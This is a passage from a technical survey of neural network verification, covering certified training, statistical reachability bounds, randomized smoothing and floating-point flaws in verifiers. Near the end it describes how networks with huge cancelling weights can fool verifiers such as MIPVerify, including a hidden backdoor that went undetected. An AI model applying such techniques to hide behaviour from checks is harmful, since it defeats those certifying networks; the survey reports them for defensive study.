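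VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the competition's regular track. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each. The time limit averaged 20 minutes. The perturbations ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values of a photograph. So verifiers can process a network of this size, but 18 selected properties are weak evidence of how often they would succeed on ordinary photographs. When only a few pixels vary, most neurons may remain stable despite the network's size.

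Standard transformers are far larger than the two in the vision-transformer benchmark. The smallest model in the original vision-transformer paper has 12 layers and 86 million parameters, over a thousand times as many as either benchmark model. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as either benchmark model.

### Language models

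No benchmark in the regular track contains a GPT-style language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. The NeuralSAT team has started working on such models with a zonotope method called ZonoGPT.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the most ambitious result on a complete language model, though it is not a strict proof. The result covers the entire smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 transformer blocks, 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method approximates the model near one input with a linear function and adds an error term to cover the difference. It then checks whether the most likely next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. With these changes limited to ε = 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples.

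The error term depends on an estimated Lipschitz constant multiplied by a safety factor. Raising this factor from 1.5 to 2 lowered the certified share from 54% to 40%, and tests then found no wrong certificates. But tests cannot show that the estimate is large enough, for the same reason that DeepGO's estimate of K can fail. The certificates also cover only small numerical changes, so a radius of 0.002 does not show what happens when one word replaces another.

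Ladner and Althoff studied synonym replacements in open-weight models with up to about 2 billion parameters, but they verified only individual layers because verifiers do not yet scale to full models. Even verifiers that scaled better could not prove every robustness property, because some are false. In their tests on GPT-2, replacing a single word with a synonym changed the predicted next token 21% of the time.

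## Training networks so that they can be verified

Even the best verifiers cannot prove robustness at a useful ε for most networks trained in the ordinary way. Often the network is not robust, and even the fast gradient sign method finds counterexamples for many images. Where the network is robust, many of its neurons are unstable on the perturbation set, so enclosures are loose and branch and bound has too many cases to check. Certified training addresses both problems by including a verifier's bounds in the training loss, so the network learns weights that make it more robust and the bounds tighter.

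Adversarial training, an older remedy, addresses only the lack of robustness. Before each update, an attack alters the training images within the ε-box, and the network learns from the altered versions. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small fast-gradient steps and moves any point that leaves the box back into it. Networks trained this way withstand attacks far better, but the training does not keep their neurons stable. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues write in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) that formal guarantees for such networks cannot be obtained in a feasible time. Even on a small MNIST network trained this way, the exact solver that Salman and colleagues used ran out of time on many images.

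### A loss computed from bounds

Training reduces a loss, a number that is small when the correct class wins clearly. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is

ln(1 + e^(-m))

where m is the margin. Each further class adds another exponential term inside the brackets. To train for robustness, one would ideally minimise the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set, but computing that is as hard as exact verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at the input that the attack found, which can only be too low. Certified training puts a lower bound on the margin into the formula, which can only make the loss too high. The bound usually comes from interval propagation.

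For the example network, with A as the correct class and a score of 2.5, the formula gives:

| Margin put into the loss | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre of the square | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True minimum on the square | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Interval lower bound | -1.5 | 1.70 |

The network is robust, but its interval loss is more than three times the true worst case. An interval loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) would prove robustness for that training input, because the bound on the margin would then be positive.

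Training lowers this loss by changing the weights and biases. If it adds a bias of -1 to both hidden neurons, their inputs range from -3 to 1, the interval bound on y falls from 4 to 2, and intervals alone prove that A wins. But y is then zero on three quarters of the square instead of one quarter, so the network distinguishes between fewer inputs. A bias of -2 would make the interval bound exact, but only because both neurons would be off everywhere and y would be zero for every input. On real data, training for tighter bounds also reduces accuracy.

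Programs usually start with ε = 0 and raise it gradually during training, because the full radius makes training unstable.

### Blending attacks and bounds

The bounds in a training loss do not have to be sound, since a verifier checks the finished network separately. Several methods take advantage of this. SABR computes interval bounds on a small box around an adversarial example instead of on the whole perturbation set. De Palma and colleagues proposed an even simpler method called MTL-IBP, which takes a weighted average:

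loss = (1 - α)·(loss at the attacked input) + α·(interval loss)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the slopes in α,β-CROWN. If the attack finds the true worst case in the example network, the blended loss is 1.09 for α = 0.5 and 0.49 for α = 0.01.

De Palma and colleagues found the best balance on CIFAR-10 at α between 0.001 and 0.01 for ε = 2/255, and near 0.5 for ε = 8/255. At the smaller radius, training only has to tighten the interval bounds slightly, because branch and bound can complete the verification. Branch and bound helps less at the larger radius, so the network itself has to be easier to verify. Accuracy on unmodified images fell steadily as α rose.

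De Palma and colleagues estimated the worst-case loss with branch and bound and found that the training losses closest to it did not produce the best networks. The best-performing losses were higher than the estimate at ε = 2/255 and lower at 8/255.

Their comparison with other methods on CIFAR-10 includes these results. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified images that the network classifies correctly.

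| Method | Standard, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 | Standard, ε = 8/255 | Certified, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval loss only | 68.1% | 56.2% | 48.9% | 35.0% |
| SABR | 79.9% | 63.3% | 52.4% | 35.1% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1% | 63.2% | 53.4% | 35.4% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

SortNet, which is not a ReLU network, has by design a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the maximum norm, whatever its weights. Changing each pixel by at most ε therefore changes each score by at most ε, so a margin above 2ε at the image itself proves robustness. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 2/255, the blended losses do much better than SortNet.

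### Shrinking the output zonotope

Training can also use the reachable set's enclosure directly. Kopetzki and Günnemann proposed a robust training procedure based on zonotopes in 2020. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, pass a zonotope through the network for each training input and minimise

(1 - τ)·(loss at the zonotope's centre) + (τ/ε)·(size of the zonotope)

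where τ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. The size is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in the zonotope's vectors, divided by the number of outputs. In the example network, class B's score has the entries 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and A's score is constant, so the size is √1.5/2, or about 0.61.

Interval training uses only the gradient for the worst case. The size term instead gives every point of the output zonotope its own gradient, and these all pull towards the centre. Koller and colleagues call these gradients a gradient set. They want networks that a single zonotope pass can verify without splitting, and they report performance competitive with other robust training methods. However, the size term also penalises harmless changes, such as when all the scores rise and fall together, which makes the zonotope long but leaves the margin the same.

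For some properties, this kind of training can replace the verifier. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to act as a barrier between the states in which a machine may start and those it must never enter. The network's output must be positive on every unsafe state and zero or negative on every starting state. It must also decrease over time wherever it equals zero, so that the machine can never cross the barrier. The loss measures how far zonotope bounds are from guaranteeing each condition. Because the zonotopes cover all the relevant states, a loss of zero proves that the machine is safe. This does not work for image classifiers, because a low loss on the training images proves nothing about new images, so each test image needs its own proof.

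### Why looser bounds train better networks

Tighter bounds usually train worse networks than intervals do, even though intervals are the loosest of the enclosures described earlier. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with five kinds of bound and verified each network with the kind used to train it. They measured tightness by how many images each method could certify on an ordinary MNIST network over a range of ε, with a higher number meaning tighter bounds.

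| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

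hBox keeps the dependence between neurons wherever they are stable and uses intervals where they are not. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output.

hBox is never looser than intervals, so any image that intervals certify on a given network, hBox certifies too. With perfect optimisation, training with hBox could therefore never do worse. The fault must lie in how gradient descent copes with the loss, and Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties.

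Continuity means that a tiny change in a weight never makes the bound jump. DeepPoly's bounds are not continuous because it switches each unstable neuron's lower line between slope 0 and slope 1. The example network is exactly at such a switch. The lower bound on y is 0 when both biases are slightly below zero and about -2 when both are slightly above. When B is the correct class, this bound enters the loss, and the gradient on one side of the switch does not reflect the drop on the other.

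Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If all the first-layer weights move in a fixed direction, interval bounds follow straight lines with occasional bends. Zonotope bounds contain the slope u/(u - l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on the weights, and each further layer combines many such ratios. Under the formula by Jovanović and colleagues, the bounds for a network with five weight layers of 100 neurons can be ratios of polynomials of degree up to 5.4 billion. That is a worst case, but their plots show zonotope losses with extra dips where gradient descent gets stuck.

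The table fits this explanation but can't establish it, because the five methods differ in several ways at once. Jovanović and colleagues tested it more directly by widening every interval before each ReLU. A constant widening of 1 on each side gave a certified accuracy of 80.0% on MNIST. They then used a widening that varied between 0 and 1 and jumped as the bounds moved, which made the bounds tighter but discontinuous. Accuracy rose slightly to 81.8% with few jumps, but fell to 57.0% on average with 1,000 times as many. So tighter bounds help, but enough jumps can outweigh that benefit.

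Removing the bad properties has proved difficult. Jovanović and colleagues tried many modified relaxations, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none beat intervals. But a schedule that mixes methods, starting with CROWN-IBP bounds and moving to intervals during training, often does better than intervals alone. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead smooths the loss so that gradient descent can work with the tighter bounds.

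### What verifiers can prove about the current networks

The Challenging Certified Training benchmark at VNN-COMP 2026 uses six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. Before choosing the instances, the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the results that Ladner and colleagues report. "Wide" networks have more channels per layer. The last column is the standard accuracy minus the shares of images that were certified or timed out. It covers the images that the network classifies correctly but that have a counterexample within ε.

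| Dataset and ε | Network | Standard | Certified | Timed out | Correct but not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 10.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 10.76% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 20.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 21.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 11.04% |
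| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 9.53% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, taking more than 830 hours without producing a verdict. The timeouts make it hard to rank the networks. At ε = 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, compared with 66.04% to 72.62% for the normal network. The wide network may be more robust and have a lower certified accuracy only because it is harder to verify.

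Allowing more time per image can narrow these ranges, but it takes much more computation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cut the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10. For their MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255, total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208, and the same networks still offered the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy.

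Kaulen and colleagues also found that published results in this field are too optimistic, because researchers commonly tune training settings on the same test images used for the final score. When the team tuned on separate images instead, every method's trade-off curve got worse.

### Robustness lost and robustness unproved

A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) therefore reports both, measuring the second with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Comparing networks takes more care, because two networks' ranges can overlap.

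At ε = 8/255, the normal CIFAR-10 network in the table has a certified accuracy of 35.49%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where the usual test radius is also 8/255. Nearly all of this 38-point difference comes from how the networks were trained. Only 1.34% of the checks on the certified network timed out, so even a perfect verifier could certify at most 36.83% of the images. The certified network is less accurate and, as far as anyone can tell, much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

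The reservation is necessary because 73.71% is only an upper limit on that network's robustness, and stronger attacks have broken earlier defences that looked robust. Even if most of that figure reflects real robustness, current verifiers are unlikely to be able to prove it.

Unproved robustness matters more at ε = 2/255. The normal network's certified accuracy is 17.5 points below its standard accuracy. Inputs on which the network is not robust account for 10.9 of those points, and the other 6.6 are undecided, meaning that robustness was neither proved nor disproved. For the wide network, more than half of the gap is undecided, so a better verifier could raise its certified accuracy considerably. Even so, the adversarially trained network's 73.71% at 8/255 is higher than the 66.04% that α,β-CROWN could certify at a quarter of that radius.

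Certified networks are less accurate than ordinary ones on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, uses an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 99.44% accuracy as its reference. The certified networks score 16 points lower at ε = 2/255 and 42 points lower at 8/255. Certified training explains only part of this difference, because the certified networks have only seven layers and the reference has a much stronger design. When *VanillaBench* compares adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture, the gap is 4.8 to 7.8 points.

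The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is wider on larger datasets. De Palma and colleagues cite a network with 57.70% accuracy under attack on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Their own best certified accuracy was 13.30% at ε = 1/255, on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64×64 pixels, with a standard accuracy of 22.73%.

### When the trade is worthwhile

The main argument for certified training is that it yields checkable guarantees. For 6,604 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, no attack that alters colour values by up to 2/255 can change the normal network's decision. Adversarial training provides no such guarantees, and its reported robustness can fall whenever someone invents a better attack. Certified training also reduces the computation needed for proofs, sometimes to a single pass of bounds.

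The argument against training networks to be verifiable is that the guarantee covers only very small changes, while the network makes many more mistakes on unmodified images. At ε = 2/255, each colour value may change by up to two steps out of 255, and the network misclassifies about one unmodified image in six. At 8/255, it misclassifies 43% of them. That error rate would be too high for most applications, even with protection against rare, deliberately chosen perturbations. This kind of training looks more worthwhile for small networks with few inputs, where it may be possible to verify a useful property with little loss of accuracy.

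Progress has also been uneven. Kaulen and colleagues found real improvements at small radii, but at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, well-tuned versions of the original 2018 interval method still rank among the best interval-based methods. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that need little computation to verify, rather than use ever longer timeouts to certify a few more images.

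## Inner approximations and statistical bounds

When a verifier returns "unknown", two other methods can still provide information about the network, though neither can prove robustness. An inner approximation can prove that the network is not robust, and random samples can bound the probability that a random perturbation pushes the output outside a given region.

### Building a set of outputs that occur

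RsU, the inner-approximation method that Kopetzki and Günnemann published in 2020, carries zonotopes through the network. At a ReLU layer, it treats each sign pattern of the unstable neurons separately:

1. It starts from the layer's zonotope, with centre c and vectors g1 to gn. It multiplies each vector gi by a factor αi between 0 and 1 and moves the centre by δi·gi, where |δi| is at most 1 - αi. This condition keeps the smaller zonotope inside the original.
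2. A linear program chooses the αi and δi. It makes the sum of the αi as large as possible while every neuron keeps its required sign throughout the smaller zonotope. If there is no solution, the sign pattern never occurs.
3. RsU sets the negative neurons to zero, which is exactly what the ReLU does to these points.

In the example network, the hidden layer's zonotope has centre (0, 0) and vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1). When both neurons must be positive, the linear program shrinks the first vector to zero, keeps the second and moves the centre to (1, 1), which gives the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The other three patterns give the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2), and the point (0, 0). The four results form the outline of the true triangle but miss its interior, because the sum of the αi is only a rough substitute for volume, and here a segment with no area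 has the largest sum.

On the segment from (2, 0) to (0, 2), class B's score y is always 2. If class A scores 1.5, this proves the network is not robust. The factors can also be used to recover an input. For example, the segment's midpoint (1, 1) comes from x = (1, 0), the counterexample found earlier.

An inner and an outer set together show how much is still uncertain. RsU shows that the maximum of y is at least 2, and the triangle relaxation shows that it is at most 3. The property therefore fails if A scores less than 2 and holds if A scores more than 3. Between those values the verdict is "unknown", and a tighter enclosure could lower the upper bound by at most 1.

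If the user limits the number of zonotopes, RsU drops the smallest ones. The rest still contain only outputs that can occur, but the dropped zonotopes may contain the only violations.

### Partial verdicts

Failing to prove robustness against one rival class does not affect the proofs against the others. Kopetzki and Günnemann compute a robustness score for each rival, which is the lowest value of the correct class's score minus the rival's. In a dataset of breast tissue samples, confusing three of the non-cancerous classes with each other matters little, but confusing any of them with carcinoma matters a lot. Their network was not robust among those three classes, but carcinoma was robust against every other class.

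Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, add an "abstract safe" verdict for cases where a verifier cannot prove that a network always chooses one particular class, but can prove that its choice always belongs to a group the analyst has defined. Suppose that the score for a stop sign lies in [1, 3], the score for a yield sign lies in [2, 4], and every other sign scores below 1. The overlap prevents a proof that the network always chooses "yield", but it always chooses one of the two. If the analyst has grouped both as critical safety signs, the verifier can return "abstract safe", and a vehicle could respond by slowing down in either case. This verdict is as sound as an ordinary proof, though its value depends on whether the grouping is sensible.

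### The 2020 experiments

Kopetzki and Günnemann tested RsU on networks that are tiny by current standards. Their MNIST network had 15 hidden neurons and took 30 summary features as input instead of 784 pixels. On ordinary ε-boxes, RsU proved non-robustness for about as many inputs as PGD successfully attacked. It did so for more inputs than PGD when the perturbation mainly raised or lowered all the features together, as a change in lighting does.

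Kopetzki and Günnemann also tested an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They ran it on a billion corners of a perturbation set with ε = 0.001 and recorded the range of each output pixel. These ranges were about half as wide as those from RsU, even though RsU was limited to 1,000 zonotopes. RsU's set contains only outputs that can occur, so the billion samples missed at least about half of the true range.

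### Statistical reachable sets

Samples are poor at finding extreme outputs, but they can limit how often a new random sample will be more extreme. Conformal inference, a statistical technique, does this without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of the outputs. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, part of the documentation for the verifier NNV, describes the basic method:

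1. Choose a probability distribution on the perturbation set, usually the uniform one. Draw some inputs and run the network on them. For each output i, record the average ci and the largest distance from it, di.
2. Draw m new inputs from the same distribution. Give each one a score, the largest value of |yi - ci|/di over all outputs i.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, Rk.
4. The statistical reachable set S is the box in which every output i lies within di·Rk of ci.

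The guarantee contains two probabilities:

Pr[ Pr[f(x) ∈ S] ≥ 1 - p ] ≥ 1 - β

The inner probability, called the coverage, is over a new random input x. The outer one, called the confidence, is over the m samples, which might by chance be unrepresentative. The box is too small only if Rk falls below the score that a random input exceeds with probability exactly p. In that case, at most m - k of the samples exceeded that score. So β is the probability that an event of probability p happens at most m - k times in m independent trials.

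Take m = 8,000, k = 7,999 and p = 0.001. Then

β = 0.999^8000 + 8000·0.001·0.999^7999 ≈ 0.003

With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of random perturbations give an output inside S. The calculation does not involve the size of the network or the number of inputs and outputs, but it does depend on p. For p = 0.000001, the same confidence requires about 8 million samples.

### Results on segmentation networks

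Segmentation networks label every pixel of an image, for example as road or pedestrian, so they can have millions of outputs. A box usually fits the outputs badly in so many dimensions. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Sasaki et al., NeurIPS 2025) therefore trains a small ReLU network to imitate the large one on the perturbation set. It encloses the small network's outputs with star sets and uses conformal inference only to compute a box for the differences between the two networks' outputs. Adding this box to the star set gives S. The differences are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the box is smaller too.

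VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation* lists these results:

| Dataset | Parameters | Outputs | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2NIST (several digits per image) | 6.8 million | 59,136 | 99.99% | 5.4 min |
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 99.9% | 4 min |
| OCTA-500 (eye scans) | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 99.9% | 3.75 min |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 99.9% | 9 min |
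| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 65.9 million | 2,490,368 | 99% | 3.5 min |

α,β-CROWN and NNV's own star-set analysis ran out of memory on these models. The coverage applies to all the outputs of a network at once, because each sample's score uses the largest deviation. But it applies to only one image, and the sampling has to start again for the next.

Training the small network becomes impractical when many pixels vary. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) instead compress about 4,000 sampled outputs to fewer dimensions and take their convex hull. For each new sample, they find the closest point in the hull and apply conformal inference to the difference between the two. This allows every pixel to vary.

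In a test on one CamVid image, only about 3 of a million fresh samples fell outside the resulting set, although the guarantee allowed 1,000. The total width of the sampled output ranges was 53% of the total width of the set's ranges, so the set was not especially tight even for random perturbations. However, the autoencoder test showed that sampled ranges can be much narrower than the true ones.

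### Sampled ranges inside linear bounds

Sampling can also tighten the neuron ranges that CROWN and similar verifiers rely on. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) replaces these ranges with the lowest and highest values that each neuron takes on random inputs. The sampled ranges are never wider than the true ranges but may be narrower, so the method, PT-LiRPA, is not sound.

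In the worked example, a network with two inputs has outputs between -33 and 18.9. CROWN encloses them in [-42, 24.3]. With ranges from 10,000 samples, the enclosure shrinks to [-34.4, 24.2], which still contains every true output.

Their simpler guarantee covers a fraction R of the perturbation set with confidence ψ. For one neuron, they give the number of samples as

n ≥ ln(1 - ψ)/ln(R)

For coverage R = 0.999 and confidence ψ = 0.99, the formula requires 4,603 samples, but it is the standard formula for a single end of a range. For both ends together, 4,603 samples give only about 94% confidence, and 99% takes about 6,600. Covering every neuron at once takes far more samples. For a network with 1,000 neurons, the extended formula requires about 11.5 million per neuron.

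A stronger version aims to cover every input in the perturbation set. It uses the gaps between the most extreme samples to estimate how far the true minimum and maximum lie beyond them, and widens each range accordingly. The estimate relies on extreme value theory, which describes the tails of distributions as the number of samples grows without limit. With a finite sample, the correction can be far too small if every sample misses a narrow dip. DeepGO's estimate of K can be too small for the same reason.

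At a stated confidence of at least 99%, PT-LiRPA certified values of ε up to 3.31 times as large as those certified by earlier probabilistic methods and up to 3.62 times as large as those certified by worst-case verifiers. Both ratios are maximums, and the second compares a probabilistic claim with a proof. PT-LiRPA also returned answers for competition instances that leading verifiers had left undecided.

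### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input and returns the class that the original network predicts most often. If that class has a probability of at least τ, where τ is above 0.5, the smoothed classifier's decision cannot change within a Euclidean distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(τ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, this radius is 0.17. The certificate must rely on an estimate of the probability from samples, so it holds only with a stated confidence, but it covers every perturbation within the radius, including one that an attacker chooses. It does not apply to the original network, and reducing σ to zero to recover that network also reduces the radius to zero.

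This difference makes one published comparison misleading. On Cityscapes, the conformal method left fewer than 0.08% of pixels undecided, while two smoothing methods left 5–28% and 7–39%. All three used the same radii, but the conformal method considered only random points within them. At the largest radius, 0.82, a random point changes each of the image's 6.3 million colour values by about 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than a tenth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so we should expect few labels to change. An attacker could concentrate the whole change on a few pixels.

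### Rare failures and attackers

Suppose class A scores 1.999996 in the example network. Class B then wins on about one millionth of the square, in a thin strip along the right edge. With 8,000 samples, the conformal box for y typically ends near 1.999, just below A's score, so the analysis reports that A wins. The statistical guarantee is correct, because far more than 99.9% of random inputs produce a y inside the box. But a gradient search from (0.5, 0) can reach a counterexample at (1, 0) just by increasing x1.

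In higher dimensions, a failure that is rare under random perturbations can be even easier for an attacker to find. For example, if a linear score adds up 784 pixels with equal weights a, and each pixel changes by a random amount between -ε and ε, the total change has a standard deviation of about 16·a·ε and exceeds 77·a·ε about once in a million samples. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the same direction can change the score by 784·a·ε. So if random perturbations cause a failure once in a million tries, the attacker can cause it with about a tenth of the permitted ε, using a single fast-gradient step.

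For security, then, a small failure probability under random perturbations is very weak evidence. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues instead draw random inputs and run a local robustness check on each one. If that check is a sound verifier, this keeps the worst-case protection, because the sampling affects only which inputs they examine and each verdict covers every perturbation of its input.

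### When the perturbations are natural noise

Defenders of probabilistic guarantees reply that many systems face noise rather than an attacker. Marzari and colleagues object that worst-case verification treats a single adversarial input the same as a large unsafe region. For a medical scanner with random sensor noise, the probability of failure may be the more useful number, and one failing input in a trillion would be a poor reason to reject the network. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible for complex systems but warns that they may miss rare events.

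This argument is good if the samples resemble the real noise. Uniform, independent changes to every pixel do not resemble blur, rain or a change in lighting, which alter many pixels together. Hashemi and colleagues assume a uniform distribution and leave protection against a mismatch to future work.

The acceptable probability also depends on how often the system runs. Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second and the noise in each frame is independent. A failure probability of one in a million per frame would mean a failure about every nine hours on average. With 99.9% coverage per frame, an output could still fall outside the set every 33 seconds on average, although not every such output would be a wrong decision.

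## Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

A proof rules out even rare failures, which a statistical bound does not, but it usually applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers. The network in use rounds most of its results, and so does the verifier, so a "proved" verdict can be wrong even when the verification method is sound. The verifier may also have bugs.

### Why the order of an addition matters

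Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit version, common in neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. It can store 16,777,216 (which is 2^24) but not 16,777,217, which it rounds back down to 16,777,216. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and -16,777,216 therefore gives a result that depends on the order:

- (16,777,216 + 1) - 16,777,216 = 0
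- (16,777,216 - 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

The correct sum is 1. With 64-bit numbers, the same thing happens at about 9 × 10^15.

Most networks contain much smaller numbers, so the errors are tiny, but a neuron may add up hundreds of products and round after each step. The order of these additions depends on the processor and the software library. Some methods compute the sum indirectly to save time. Winograd convolution, for example, rearranges the calculation, which makes the rounding errors larger. The same weights can therefore give slightly different scores on different machines.

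The difference between exact and 32-bit arithmetic matters when the margin is smaller than the rounding error. If class A scores 2.00000001 in the example network, it wins on the whole square, because B's score never exceeds 2. A proof of this in exact arithmetic is correct, but a 32-bit program rounds A's score to 2, so the two classes tie at (1, 0).

Verifiers also make rounding errors. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, point out that Reluplex and nnenum both use floating-point arithmetic for speed. "Exact" analysis is therefore usually exact only in theory.

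### Misclassified inputs in regions declared robust

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these errors can make a robustness proof false. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the problem into a mixed-integer program for a commercial solver. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they took 32 images each that MIPVerify had proved robust on a small convolutional network. They then did the following for each image:

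1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the input in the perturbation set with almost the smallest margin.
3. They made tiny random changes to this input, staying inside the perturbation set, and kept those that lowered the margin in the running program.

They ran each network with five implementations of convolution, two for ordinary processors and three for GPUs, which made 320 cases. In 82 cases, they found a misclassified input in a region that MIPVerify had declared robust. The Winograd implementation failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the other four failed in 50 of 256. In 18 cases, the input from step 2 was already misclassified without any random changes.

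Jia and Rinard showed that someone who can choose the image can find a false proof. They moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these figures do not measure how often proofs fail on ordinary images.

Looser bounds gave some accidental protection. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it made no false claims about them. But Jia and Rinard built a network on which CROWN's proof failed with all five implementations. The network's scores differed by only about 10^-7, and they note that another layer could multiply the scores by 10 million to make them look normal. The rounding error would then be as large as an ordinary margin.

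### Networks designed to mislead a verifier

Zombori and colleagues built a network that makes MIPVerify miss an entire class. One neuron adds a huge number, subtracts it, and then adds a signal between 0 and 1. When the network runs, the signal is added last, so it survives. The solver behind MIPVerify can use a different order of calculation, in which the signal can disappear like the 1 in the addition above. MIPVerify then finds only one class on the whole input range, although the running network outputs the other class on part of it.

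They tried 8,500 settings with three different solvers, and MIPVerify wrongly returned "proved" every time. The huge weights are easy to notice, so they also tested a version that spreads them over 20 or 50 layers. It misled MIPVerify with all three solvers in every test except at the smallest total weight, where it succeeded in more than 92% of cases.

Zombori and colleagues also used the technique to hide a backdoor in an MNIST network, so that a chosen mark in the image changes the network's behaviour. The verifier did not detect it. This attack relies on huge numbers cancelling exactly, so making very small random changes to the weights defeats it. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

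A verifier can avoid rounding errors in its own bounds and still be wrong about the deployed network. A network's designer can include a sum like the one above as a switch that equals 1 on one machine and 0 on another. The network then behaves well in exact arithmetic but swaps its two classes in one deployment. Careful arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because it correctly finds that the sum is 1. Existing networks of this kind mislead every sound verifier that their designers knew of.

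Both kinds of attack require control over the network's weights, so they are a serious concern for an authority that certifies networks from suppliers it does not trust. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce huge weights that cancel exactly.

### Programming errors and benchmarks with known answers

A mistake in a single formula can make a verifier unsound, and such a mistake is hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property in the vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In 2026, ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200 on the same benchmark.

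Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created test networks with hidden counterexamples for *SoundnessBench*. They trained each network to misclassify a few chosen inputs by a small margin, while adversarial training made it robust elsewhere. They discarded any counterexample that strong attacks could find, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. The benchmark also includes images without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

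Four verifiers took the test, with a limit of 100 seconds per property, and three of them returned false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT returned false proofs on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. Both rely on a library called auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that the distance between windows always equals their width. Its developers have since fixed the error.
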